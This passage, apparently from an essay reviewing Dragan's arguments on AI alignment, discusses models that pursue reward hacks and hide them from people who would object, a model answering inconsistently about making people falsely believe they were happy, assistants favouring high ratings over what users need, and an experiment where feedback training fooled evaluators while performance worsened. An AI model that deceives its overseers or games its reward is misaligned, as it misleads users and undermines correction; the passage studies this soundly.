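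As with the hidden error messages, the concept misalignment is in the training process, not in the model's understanding of people. Dragan thinks better understanding might even make things worse. If a model thought people wanted the hack, it would have no reason to hide it, so they could discover and correct it. But a model that knows they would object and pursues the reward anyway has a reason to deceive them. This last step depends on the model pursuing its goal coherently in new situations, which Dragan presents as an assumption.

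Developers could ask the model what people want and use its answers as the target. Dragan finds this promising, but she describes a model whose answer depended on how it was asked. When asked whether it would make people falsely believe they were happy, the model answered no if it had to explain itself and yes if it could only answer yes or no. This is one anecdote about an older model, and Dragan says she doesn't know how much models have learned about human values.

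I think the objection is right about common human concepts. Merker and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a list of eight features for the coffee task and asked which a typical person would consider necessary. Their robot used the answers to ignore objects such as an apple and a fork, and it did at least as well as the random methods in every comparison. This was an easy test, but in 2015 a robot would have needed an engineer to write the list.

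Knowing what people typically want is different from knowing how one person understands her situation now. A model that knows most people like good coffee and often overlook doors has a sensible prior, but it still doesn't know whether Alice has noticed this particular door. With the client's poster, a system could likewise know everything about five-year-olds and still choose a reasonable but wrong interpretation. People have this trouble too. In the study with the real arm, participants knew all four aims of the task, but after watching the robot's path they often misidentified the one it had neglected. They did much better when the robot told them. A more intelligent model will make better use of the evidence, but when two explanations predict the same behaviour, it has to ask or wait for better evidence.

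An assistant that learns what people understand may still not act on it. It might correctly infer that Alice hasn't noticed the door and still bring her fast food without comment, if users give higher ratings to assistants that do as they are told. Keeping the reward uncertain, as inverse reward design does, would help when the feedback is ambiguous. But Dragan points out that it doesn't help when the feedback is systematically biased, and showing labellers what a system can do corrects only some of their mistakes.

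The evidence on this point must come from what trained systems do, because a model's answers to questions about human values don't show what its training rewards. Dragan cites an experiment in which researchers at Berkeley, Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model on human feedback for a task where they knew the true reward. Evaluators thought the model had improved, but its performance had got worse. This supports her claim that training can give a model the wrong target, but not her further claim that the model has better information about what people want than that target reflects. To test the second claim, researchers could ask the same model which of its answers the evaluators would have preferred if they had seen everything, then compare its answer with its trained behaviour.
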